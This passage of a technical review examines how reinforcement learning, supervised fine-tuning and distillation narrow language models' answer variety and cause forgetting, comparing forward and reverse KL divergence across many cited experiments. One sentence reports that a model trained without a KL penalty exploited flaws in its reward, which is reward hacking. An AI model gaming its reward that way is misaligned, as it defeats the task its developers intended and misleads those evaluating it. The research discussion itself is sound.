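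Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a mechanism that could produce such a route. Give each answer its own logit and follow the exact gradient of expected reward. With 0/1 rewards, their equation for two correct answers becomes

d/dt log [ q(y₁) / q(y₂) ] = (1 − c) · [ q(y₁) − q(y₂) ]

where c is the student's current probability of being correct. The more common answer pulls ahead although both earn the same reward, because each answer's update is multiplied by its own probability. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the ratio grows exponentially. With 0/1 rewards it should grow much more slowly in the later stages, since the factor 1 − c shrinks as the student improves.

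We can solve the equations for the quadratic example, treating all wrong answers as one option.

| Student is correct | Factoring : formula | Probability of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 9 : 1 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 25 : 1 | 1.9% |
| 90% | 73 : 1 | 1.2% |
| 99% | 238 : 1 | 0.4% |

The tilted target would keep the two methods at 9:1 at every stage, with the formula at 9% once the student is correct 90% of the time. The actual student narrows, and most of the damage to the rarer method comes late, when little accuracy is left to gain. The numbers depend on how the wrong answers are distributed. If they are spread thinly over very many options, the student's ratio already reaches about 720:1 at 90% accuracy.

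A KL penalty pushes the model back towards the original 9:1 ratio. But with reverse KL, the push on each answer is also multiplied by that answer's probability, so it is weak for answers the model has almost stopped giving. This may be why Dymetman's student collapsed even though it could represent its target.

In a grid world, Sinha and colleagues gave two destinations the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only seven to the other. A model trained with GRPO reached both early in training, but later went to the one with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time. An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, did not prevent this. Insufficient exploration can't explain this result, since the model had already reached both destinations.

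#### Small samples and shared weights

This mechanism can't make a problem unsolvable if the model trains on that problem alone, no matter how much the common answers grow. Training follows the gradient of c, so c rises even as it concentrates on fewer correct answers. This also holds for finite samples in the simplest case, where each answer has its own logit and the model takes one GRPO step on fresh samples without a penalty. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the step raises the logits of the sampled correct answers, lowers those of the sampled wrong ones and leaves all others unchanged. The probability of a correct answer therefore can't fall, whichever answers are sampled.

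A real model uses the same weights for all problems, so updates that help on one can damage another. Small groups make this damage harder to repair. If the student solves a hard problem 0.5% of the time, 96% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and those groups give GRPO no signal to preserve that ability while it trains on other problems. With groups of 32, the share falls to 85%. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that larger groups gave a higher pass@128, although they didn't test the mechanism directly.

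The clearest evidence of interference comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries and then tested it on mathematics. After GRPO without a penalty, average pass@k (k between 8 and 64) on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 60.4% to 52.4%. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, pass@64 fell from 95% to 77.5%. The training data contained no mathematics, so no target or reward for the mathematics problems can explain the loss.

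Li, Zhou and colleagues also found that models trained with ordinary methods could still solve only about 85% of previously solved problems within eight attempts. Some of the missing 15% is due to chance. If the base model solves a problem on 10% of attempts and happened to solve it in the first test, it would solve it again within eight attempts only 57% of the time. The average scores don't have this bias, so they are better evidence of a loss.

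### Experiments that change the divergence

To prevent these losses, Li, Zhou and colleagues replaced the reverse-KL penalty with either forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, both of which they regard as mass-covering. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each prompt from the base model. They put prompts with at least six correct answers (seven for Qwen models) into a rehearsal set and stored a correct base-model answer for each. They then trained the student for reward on the remaining prompts, without any penalty, and trained it on the rehearsal set to minimise the divergence, computed from the stored answers.

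The table shows the results for the Llama model trained on SQL. "Greedy" is the accuracy of the single answer the model gives when it always chooses the most likely token, and it is used here in place of pass@1. The training questions came from BIRD, and Spider is a different dataset.

| | BIRD, greedy | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
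| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward-KL rehearsal | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| JS rehearsal | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Rehearsal clearly helped on questions unlike the training data, but the results don't support the claim that reverse KL speeds up the loss. On BIRD, the reverse-KL penalty raised pass@16 by about four points compared with no penalty, and did as well as forward KL. It made no difference on Spider and made results worse on mathematics. Yue and colleagues found that a weak reverse-KL penalty greatly lowered pass@128 on the kind of problems used in training. Because the penalty's effect changes sign between experiments, and the narrowing also occurs without it, the penalty is unlikely to be the main cause.

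When Li, Zhou and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the outcome depended on the model. For Llama, average pass@k fell from 55.1% to 51.8% without a penalty and to 49.6% with reverse KL, but only to 54.4% with forward-KL rehearsal. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all the methods raised it from the base model's 65.4%, to 67.7% with GRPO, 68.0% with reverse KL and 70.4% with forward-KL rehearsal.

Besides the direction of the KL, the forward-KL method differs from the reverse-KL penalty in that it uses answers written by the base model, keeps only the correct ones, and excludes the easiest prompts from reward training. Minimizing forward KL on these stored answers is the same as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the experiment compares reinforcement learning with and without a small amount of supervised rehearsal.

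Most of the gain came from the rehearsal itself. When Li, Zhou and colleagues kept the same split but nearly switched off the JS term, pass@16 on BIRD was only 68.1%, about the same as for GRPO. Excluding easy prompts therefore added little on its own, despite the earlier evidence that training on problems a model usually solves can lower pass@256. Applying both reward training and rehearsal to every prompt raised pass@16 to 76.6%, above the base model's, but greedy accuracy dropped to 57.4%.

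Li, Zhou and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of KL direction in a series of runs that used the same rehearsal procedure with a family of divergences between reverse and forward KL. As they moved towards forward KL, pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.1% to 82.5% and 83.6%, and then to 85.7% with forward KL. On BIRD it rose from 69.1% to 71.6%. This is the paper's best evidence that the divergence matters, but it isn't conclusive. The same coefficient can have a weaker or stronger effect with a different divergence, and changing only the coefficient of the Jensen-Shannon term moved the scores by similar amounts.

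The method in *Beyond Mode Collapse* is further from forward KL than its description suggests. For each group of answers sampled by the student, it builds a target distribution over those answers, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/α), where α is a temperature. It then adds a mean squared error loss that moves the student's relative preferences within the group towards this target. Li, Li and colleagues chose this loss because forward KL's gradients can explode when the student's probability for an answer approaches zero. Since every answer comes from the student, the loss can't cover a correct answer that the student failed to sample.

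On text versions of hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes, this method scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On versions with images, it scored 43.1%, compared with 38.4%, and mathematics scores improved by 2 points. Evening out the student's preferences among sampled answers seems to help, but these main results measure solution quality rather than pass@k, and they don't compare forward with reverse KL.

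SAGE, which raised pass@256, instead keeps reverse KL and changes the distribution to which the penalty anchors the student. When Lee and colleagues dropped the penalty instead of changing the anchor, the model exploited flaws in the reward, which is known as reward hacking. A forward-KL penalty moved probability to undesirable answers. Together, SAGE and MARA show that reverse KL is compatible with more variety when the target distribution allows it.

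A better target doesn't always prevent narrowing, though. Sinha and colleagues tested several methods on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid answers, and measured the share of valid answers that the trained model could still find. One method was FlowRL, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* describes as minimising reverse KL to a target based only on reward. Such a target gives equally good answers equal probability, yet FlowRL found about as few of the valid answers as GRPO did.

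| | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16% | 32% | 10% |
| FlowRL | 13% | 27% | 11% |
| IPS-GRPO | 44% | 90% | 61% |

IPS-GRPO, Sinha and colleagues' own method, divides the reward for each outcome by that outcome's frequency in the sampled group. This cancels the factor that makes the probabilities of common answers grow faster. If N outcomes are correct and we use exact probabilities, the update to each logit is N · [ h(y) − q(y) ], where h is the even distribution over the correct outcomes. This is N times the forward-KL update towards h. IPS-GRPO therefore changes both the target and, in effect, the direction of the divergence, whereas FlowRL changes only the target.

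This comparison partly supports the usual claim, but for a different reason than its proponents give. The likely cause is that each update is weighted by the student's own probability, which slows the recovery of rare answers even when the ideal student would keep them. Plain reward maximisation has the same weighting, so removing the reverse-KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. HypoSpace makes the correction unusually easy because a program can tell which valid answer the model has given. In most mathematics problems, all correct solutions end in the same final answer, so a program would first have to decide which solutions count as different.

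## Does supervised fine-tuning preserve a model's variety and its other skills?

SFT often makes a model's answers less varied and weakens its other skills, even though it doesn't weight its updates by the student's own probabilities. If mass-covering worked as the usual explanation suggests, SFT would preserve both the variety and the skills.

### Variety during fine-tuning

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, trained Gemma-2-2B for ten epochs on 30,000 reworded mathematics problems with solutions. At several points during training, they sampled 100 solutions to each test problem in GSM8K. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then fell. The model also came to give fewer different final answers to each problem, use fewer different sequences of arithmetic operations, and write solutions that differed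 less in meaning. By the end, it put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning for each problem.

Pass@k doesn't always fall much. With a tuned sampling temperature, Qwen-2.5-0.5B's pass@8 fell from 76.0% at the best checkpoint to 73.7% at the last one.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a similar narrowing in open-ended writing. They trained six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers. They measured Self-BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when answers to the same prompt share more words and phrases. On story prompts, the score rose from between 9 and 14 to between 22 and 25 for five of the models, while the judged quality of the stories improved. The sixth model, Qwen-3-8B, had a slight drop, from 24.9 to 22.3.

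### Where one family of models lost its variety

SFT is usually only the first stage of post-training, so a finished model's lack of variety could come from a later one. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated the stages using Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. They followed three lines of 7-billion-parameter models, all descended from the same base model:

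- Think went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, came next, followed by RLVR without a KL penalty.
- Instruct started from the Think model as it stood after SFT. It then went through a second round of SFT on more varied data without reasoning traces, followed by its own DPO and RLVR.
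- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics to creative writing, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the average changes, including the one for Instruct's SFT stage, as percentages of the base model's variety.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
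|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, the forward-KL stage caused nearly all of the loss of variety, and reinforcement learning slightly reversed it. But in the Instruct line, a second round of SFT made the answers more varied, raising them from 38% to 62% of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues think this is probably because the Instruct data came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. The data also covered different tasks and left out the reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

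RL-Zero's 93% for variety is less impressive than it would be if the models had improved as much as Think, because a method that barely changes a model will naturally preserve its variety. The RL-Zero models answered between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

Some of Think's loss of variety was also desirable, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers. To separate out this effect, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. The share of the loss that remained was 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% and less than 10% on two sets of programming tasks, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions with checkable requirements.

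The loss of variety among correct answers hardly affected pass@16 on GSM8K, where all the models solved 94% to 97% of the problems. The loss matters more when users combine several answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4.

### Variety moves towards that of the data

The Instruct result suggests that SFT has no fixed effect on variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, using data whose variety they could measure. They divided the probability that two of the model's answers to the same prompt agree by the same probability for people's answers. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices as they do.

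They trained four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large opinion surveys, using prompts that described the respondent's demographic group. Before training, three of the models gave answers that were too uniform on every survey, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

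In a second experiment, they trained the same models on programs that people had submitted to coding exercises. They compared the structure of the programs, because two programs are almost never identical. The two Qwen models started out more varied than the human programmers and the two Gemma models less varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. After ordinary SFT, all four were closer to 1.

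Forward KL makes this convergence unavoidable if training gets close enough to its target. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the student's and the target's probabilities of agreement differ by at most

√KL(p ‖ q)

By Pinsker's inequality, if two distributions have a KL divergence of D, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most √(D/2). For two independent answers, D is twice the divergence for one answer, or 2 KL(p ‖ q). The probabilities that the two answers agree under p and under q therefore differ by at most √KL(p ‖ q). For example, a forward KL of 0.01 nats keeps these probabilities within 0.1 of each other.

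The bound is useful for survey answers, which involve a single choice, but much less useful for long solutions. It is uninformative once the forward KL reaches one nat, which happens in a 1,000-token solution at an average of 0.001 nats per token.

These results are compatible with the losses in the other studies. Forward KL makes the student cover its training data, whether those data are more or less varied than its previous answers. The survey data contained thousands of people's opinions, so SFT made three overly uniform models more varied. Think's data came from two teachers that had themselves been post-trained, and the student ended up with a similarly narrow range. Klypa and Cherednichenko's story results fit this too. Their six models started with Self-BLEU scores between 9 and 25, but after training on the same data they all scored between 22 and 25. Qwen-3-8B may be an exception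 only because it started near the level that the others reached after training.

### One answer per prompt, seen many times

Narrow sources aren't the only cause. A training set usually contains just one answer per prompt, even if the process that produced it could have given many others. Suppose people give two answers to a question equally often, so that any two people agree half the time. If the training set has n answers to this question and the student copies their exact proportions, two of the student's answers agree on average with probability

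1/2 + 1/(2n)

This is 55% with ten answers per prompt and 100% with one. The data may favour different answers on different prompts, so the student has no overall bias towards either answer, but its answers to each prompt still vary less than people's do.

A model trained for a short time can avoid this by learning from similar prompts. In the survey experiment, 3,000 examples were enough, even though Skobelev and colleagues evaluated up to 18,270 combinations of question and demographic group per survey. But they chose the survey checkpoints by early stopping, which ends training before the student fits its examples too closely. Training on very little data could still make things worse. On one survey, it raised Qwen3.5-2B's ratio to 2.22, and larger training sets brought the ratio back towards 1.

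Dang and colleagues trained for ten epochs, which gave the model more chance to fit individual solutions. They attribute the loss of variety to overconfidence, and show how it arises in a linear classifier. Once the classifier gets every training example right, training can keep lowering the loss by enlarging its weights, which pushes its probabilities towards 0 or 1. It becomes just as confident on new examples, including the ones it gets wrong. In their simulation, pass@1 on new examples kept rising while pass@k fell. The language model's test problems similarly split into those it almost always solved and those it almost never solved.

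The effect was milder with broader data. Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on about 114,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The model gave fewer distinct answers to AIME24 problems, and its pass@16 and pass@32 eventually rose more slowly but didn't fall. This agrees with the gain in pass@k that Yue and colleagues saw after distillation from R1, so a student can solve more problems while its answers become less varied.

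Later reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is unlikely to restore this variety, because its target distribution keeps the starting model's proportions among equally good answers. Dang and colleagues averaged the weights of an early SFT checkpoint and a late one. This restored almost all of the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1, which sampling at a higher temperature did not achieve.

Other researchers have changed the loss. GEM is equivalent to cross-entropy with a temperature applied to the student, and λ-PR stops training on tokens that are already likely. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) discourages extreme probabilities only where several next tokens are plausible. Klypa and Cherednichenko's TOFU combines GEM with extra weight on tokens to which the student gives too little probability. TOFU gave a higher pass@k than cross-entropy for all three models on all three mathematics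 benchmarks. Its average success rate was lower than with cross-entropy in eight of the nine cases, so the gain came from greater variety rather than greater reliability.

### Which method forgets more?

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills during training on new ones. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues measured it in four instruction-following models, two from the Llama 3 family (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two from Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion). They trained each model on one of three tasks: IFEval, the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, or the number puzzle Countdown. They then tested it on the other two tasks, competition mathematics, and two sets of safety prompts.

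Each model went through three kinds of training, for two epochs each:

- SFT used correct answers written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.
- Self-SFT used the model's own correct answers, from five samples per prompt that it had produced before training.
- Reinforcement learning used GRPO with a 0/1 reward and a KL penalty of 0.05.

The table shows results for the two larger models. The first number is the gain in accuracy on the trained task, and the second is the average drop on the other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement. The table also includes plain REINFORCE, which Chen and colleagues ran as a check.

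| | Trained on IFEval | Trained on MMLU | Trained on Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |

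SFT caused more forgetting than GRPO in every case. Models trained with SFT improved more on IFEval, but on Countdown they improved less than half as much and still lost about 30 points or more on other tasks. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the models did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten epochs.

SFT caused forgetting even without an outside teacher. In the two smallest models, self-SFT lowered accuracy on other tasks by 3 to 35 points, compared with at most 1.6 for GRPO. In three of the six comparisons, self-SFT lowered accuracy more than SFT on the larger model's answers did.

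### A simulation with one peak or two

These results seem to contradict the usual picture, in which a mass-covering student keeps everything and a mode-seeking one loses old peaks as it moves to new ones. Chen and colleagues tried to resolve this with a simulation. The target distribution has a large peak at −3 for old skills, with 75% of the probability, and a smaller one at 3.5 for the new task. They measured the student's overlap with each peak and trained it until its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9.

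The first test used a student with a single peak, which started near the old peak. Forward KL reduced the student's overlap with the old peak by 0.64, and reverse KL reduced it by 0.70. Forward KL therefore preserved slightly more, which fits the usual picture. The difference was small because a student with one peak has to give up much of the old position to reach the new one.

Chen and colleagues then gave the student two peaks, a large one near the old skills and a small one at 0.5, between the old and new positions. With reverse KL, the small peak moved to the new task and the large one stayed almost unchanged. With forward KL, the small peak first became wider, and then probability moved over from the old peak, reducing the overlap there by 0.12. At a lower learning rate, forward KL preserved the old peak but didn't learn the new task. They argue that a real language model is more like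 the student with two peaks, so reverse KL should cause less forgetting.

Even in the simulation, training with reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when Chen and colleagues increased the distance between the student's small peak and the new task from 3 units to between 4 and 6.

This is also a flawed comparison of the two directions. According to the figure captions, the forward-KL samples came only from the new peak, although an appendix describes the whole mixture as the target. The captions must be right in the one-peak case, because the single Gaussian that best fits the whole mixture by forward KL overlaps only about 40% of the new peak, far too little for a gain of 0.9. Forward KL therefore had no samples from the old peak to cover. This is a fair model of SFT on a new task, whose data seldom include old tasks, but the forgetting then comes from what the data leave out. If the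 samples had come from the whole mixture, a student with two peaks could have matched it exactly under either direction.

### Fresh answers and stored answers

Chen and colleagues' experiments with language models give a better explanation than the simulation. They removed the KL penalty from GRPO and found a similar balance of learning and forgetting, except in the Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, which doesn't compare each answer with its group, learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little. They conclude that the protection against forgetting comes from training on-policy, meaning on answers the current student has just written.

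They describe this as a consequence of mode-seeking, but the experiments suggest that the divergence is not the cause. Without a KL penalty, GRPO no longer minimises reverse KL to any fixed target, yet it still preserves old skills. Chen and colleagues also tested Iterative-SFT, which samples new answers from the student at the start of each epoch and trains on the correct ones with ordinary cross-entropy. It roughly matched or exceeded SFT's accuracy on the new task, with little or no forgetting. Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT use the same loss and both train on the student's own correct answers, but they differ in how recently the student generated those answers.

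Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached the same conclusion from different comparisons. They tested four objectives, with and without on-policy data and with and without a term that makes wrong answers less likely. The on-policy methods preserved old skills better whether or not they had that term.

The age of an answer could matter even when the student already answers every prompt correctly. Fresh answers then appear in exactly the proportions that the student gives them, so the average cross-entropy gradient is zero and training doesn't change the model. With stored answers, the student can still lower its loss by moving towards those particular texts, so its weights keep changing, possibly with side effects on other tasks. The papers don't test this explanation directly, but it would account for the difference between self-SFT and Iterative-SFT. It would also connect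 forgetting to the loss of variety, since repeated training on stored answers can cause both.

Answers from another model add a further difficulty. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that SFT data contain many tokens to which the model gives a low probability while confidently predicting a different one. Such tokens are rare in the model's own answers. Cross-entropy produces the largest gradients on unlikely tokens, and leaving these ones out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting in a pilot study. They can't be the whole explanation, though, because self-SFT starts from answers that the student wrote itself.

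The conflict may come from the style of the answers rather than their correctness. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier that can express each correct answer in several styles. SFT on correct examples also trains the classifier to match their style, which can shift the boundary between correct and incorrect answers for earlier tasks. Reinforcement learning with exact gradients avoids this problem if the classifier starts with no preference between styles, because the reward doesn't depend on style.

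### Does distance from the base model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose a more general rule, that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model from its base on the new task, measured as KL(b ‖ q) averaged over prompts from that task. They argue that on-policy methods cause less forgetting because, among all the ways of solving the task, these methods find one close to the base model.

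The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with many training settings. GRPO without a KL penalty left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them, especially when the training task was mathematics. A quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

The rule worked even better in a small network that Shenfeld and colleagues could train to convergence. The task was to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Any digit of the correct parity counted as a right answer, so many different distributions were perfectly accurate. The researchers measured forgetting on a second task, recognising clothing, and the KL divergence explained 96% of its variation. They also calculated which perfectly accurate distribution was closest to the base model, and used it to supply the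 labels for SFT. Training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, even though the loss was a forward KL.

That result is hard to reconcile with self-SFT, which forgot far more than GRPO. Self-SFT takes its answers from the base model conditioned on being correct, which is the always-correct distribution closest to the base model in KL(q ‖ b). One important difference is that the small network could be trained on as many labels as necessary, while self-SFT had at most five stored answers per prompt, so it could fit those answers instead of the distribution they came from. A good target for SFT may not help much if the student is trained on only a small sample from it.

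Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. Across their two smallest models, all three tasks and all three methods, the correlation was 0.52, which corresponds to 27% of the variation in forgetting. Pooling the tasks makes a strong correlation harder to find, because longer answers tend to have larger divergences, and the Countdown values were far larger than the others. But even within a single task, a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. When they trained the smaller Llama model on MMLU, SFT moved it further than self-SFT (48 nats against 39) but caused less forgetting (29 points against 35).

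In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned a science task faster with SFT than with reinforcement learning, but SFT disrupted more of the internal circuits behind the model's earlier skills.

Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. It damaged mathematics skills in Li, Zhou and colleagues' experiment with database queries. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that process images and text on five tasks in succession, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They found that standard reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting. They suggest that earlier studies missed this because those studies used old datasets, which the models may have seen in pretraining, or a narrow range of tasks.

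Luo and colleagues argue that the usual penalty fails because it measures the divergence on prompts from the new task, while forgetting happens on the old ones. They prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the change in a model's average reward on an old task is at most

√( KL(old model ‖ new model) / 2 )

where the divergence is over whole answers to the old task's prompts. To guarantee a loss of no more than 10 percentage points, it would have to stay below 0.02 nats. From the old model's point of view this is a forward KL, and a developer could minimise it by SFT on the old model's answers to old prompts. Such prompts may not always be necessary: Li, Zhou and colleagues preserved mathematics skills by rehearsing the base model's correct answers to database questions alone.

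## What changes when only the direction of the KL divergence changes?

Distillation allows a cleaner test of the KL direction than comparing SFT with reinforcement learning, which can't isolate its effect because the target and the source of the prefixes usually change too. With access to the teacher's full next-token distribution, researchers can keep the teacher, prompts and starting model fixed while varying the direction and the prefix source separately.

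### Invented facts and branching trees

Tang and Yang used this design to test whether on-policy distillation teaches a student new facts or new ways of combining facts it already has. They invented the facts, because nobody can check exactly what a model has learned from ordinary text. Each fact is a table that assigns a random digit to every pair of digits. To apply a table to two four-digit numbers, the model looks up the two first digits, then the two second digits, and so on, which gives another four-digit number. A model that hasn't learned the table can only guess, and is right about once in 10,000 attempts.

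The skill is combining seven such operations on eight numbers. In a chain, each operation uses the previous result and the next number. In a branching tree, the model works out separate branches and joins them later, so it has to reuse results it wrote several steps earlier.

Tang and Yang created the students by fine-tuning four base models (Qwen3 0.6B and 4B, Gemma-2 2B, and OLMo 3 7B) on 20 tables and on chains. The students used these tables reliably, but solved at most 2% of the test trees and almost nothing that involved five withheld tables. The teachers were copies of each student trained further on the withheld tables, on trees, or on both. An unchanged copy served as a control. Each teacher had the same architecture and the same number of added trainable parameters as its student, so no student was too small to copy its teacher.

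The first runs used the usual combination of student prefixes and reverse KL. Averaged over the four models, students of the tree teacher solved 79.1% of trees whose shapes were in neither their own training data nor the teacher's, compared with 0.7% for the control. Students of the fact teacher correctly solved only 13.1% of single operations with withheld tables and 0.5% of chains made up entirely of such operations. They wrote out every step in the correct format, but with wrong digits. Students of the teacher with both additions also did much better on new tree shapes than on withheld tables.

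Tang and Yang then tried all four combinations of direction and prefix source on two of the models. With student prefixes, switching from reverse to forward KL raised accuracy on the withheld facts from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma-2-2B. With teacher prefixes, forward KL gave almost the same results, 54% and 93%. Accuracy on these facts therefore depended heavily on the direction and hardly at all on the prefix source.

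For the trees, the direction hardly affected Qwen3-4B's accuracy, which was 76.8% under reverse KL and 76.4% under forward KL. Student prefixes improved accuracy in three of four comparisons, and in all four the student assigned higher probability to the teacher's solutions to unseen trees. Tang and Yang conclude that the direction determines whether facts transfer, while student-written text drives the transfer of skill.

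The second half of that conclusion is less certain for Gemma. With student prefixes, changing from reverse to forward KL made the teacher's solutions about 4,000 times as likely on average (12 bits), whereas changing the prefix source made them only 6 to 13 times as likely. This measure favours forward KL, which trains the student to cover the teacher's answers, but it still shows that the direction affected more than the facts. All these results come from one random seed and one learning rate.

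### Why reverse KL might miss a fact

Tang and Yang explain the result by the vanishing gradient for rare answers. But they also describe these students as spreading probability over digits they can't tell apart, in which case the right digit isn't rare. Suppose the student gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, while the teacher is almost certain of the right one and gives each of the others 0.001%. The gradient on the right digit's logit then has a magnitude of 0.90 under forward KL and 1.04 under reverse KL. An undecided student gets just as strong a signal from reverse KL, so for Tang and Yang's explanation to work, something else must first make the right digit rare.

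Shared weights could do this. Early in training, a student might have learned to use the first digit of a pair but not the second, and so give the same probabilities for all ten entries in a row of the table. Suppose 7 is the right answer for three of those entries and 4 for one. Forward KL is lowest when the student gives 7 three times as often as 4, while average reverse KL, assuming the same nearly certain teacher, is lowest when it gives 7 about ten times as often. Under reverse KL, the student would then rarely give the less common digits while it was still learning where they belong. Zucchet and Linderman's small model, which also shared its weights between contexts, lost entropy under reverse KL.

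Nobody has tested this explanation on the tables, but the sampling results are compatible with it. Drawing 32 answers instead of one raised the share of withheld operations solved only from 13.1% to 15.7%. If a student got three of the four digits right and spread its probability evenly over the ten values of the other, 32 samples would include the right answer 97% of the time. Most failures must therefore involve either confident mistakes or several uncertain digits.

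### Facts from the news

To check whether this carries over to ordinary language, Tang and Yang collected 809 questions about facts that became public in 2026, after the training cutoff of Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained one teacher on the answers and another on competition mathematics.

| | Facts from 2026 | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Teacher of facts | 84.6% | 13.9% |
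| Teacher of mathematics | 12.2% | 43.8% |
| Student of the fact teacher | 9.6% | 19.4% |
| Student of the mathematics teacher | 10.8% | 23.9% |

The student made no net gain in factual knowledge, even though distillation used the same questions as the test. In mathematics it closed about a quarter of the gap to its teacher, but this gain is uncertain because it amounts to 13 more problems out of 201. Every run used reverse KL, so this experiment can't show that forward KL would have done better.

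*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison between the two KL directions. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student with the correct answer in its prompt. The student's prompt contains only the question, and the student is trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each position of the correct answer. The prefixes come from the dataset, so they stay the same when the direction changes.

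Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on 400 questions about recent news, then asked about the same events in different words. Its accuracy was 1.5% before training, 38% after training with forward KL and 11% after training with reverse KL. On a second task, calling the right software tool with the right arguments, accuracy rose from 34% to 66% with forward KL and 56% with reverse KL. Plain SFT, which also uses forward KL but without the teacher's probabilities, scored 37% on the news and 61% on tool use, so most of the advantage on the news came from forward KL itself rather than from the teacher's richer probabilities.

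The result for facts agrees well with Tang and Yang's. The ten-point difference in tool use is harder to reconcile with a simple division between facts and skills, though the test had only 97 requests. One possible reason is that the student didn't write the prefixes in this experiment, and reverse KL can be fragile on text from another source.

But forward KL wasn't enough by itself. Zhu and colleagues also tested SDFT, an earlier method that uses the same kind of teacher but has the student write the prefixes. Even with forward KL, SDFT reached only 10% on the news questions, and changing the learning rate didn't help much. This seems to conflict with Tang and Yang's finding that the prefix source doesn't matter for facts.

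But the student has more chances to learn in the table task. The model looks up each digit separately, so the teacher can still supply the next digit after a mistake. In an answer about the news, if the student begins with the wrong name, there may be no natural place for the right one. Tang and Yang's training also visited each entry in the withheld tables about 1,300 times on average, while Zhu and colleagues went through each news question four times. Student prefixes may therefore be enough for learning facts only if the student gets many attempts.

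### Stability with a smaller student

Piskorz and colleagues studied the more common case in which the student is much smaller than the teacher. They distilled Llama models from 8 billion parameters to 1 billion, and Qwen2.5 models from 7 billion to 1.5 billion, on medical questions, science questions and the number puzzle Countdown. In the main Llama experiments, they ran each combination of KL direction, prefix source and learning rate three times.

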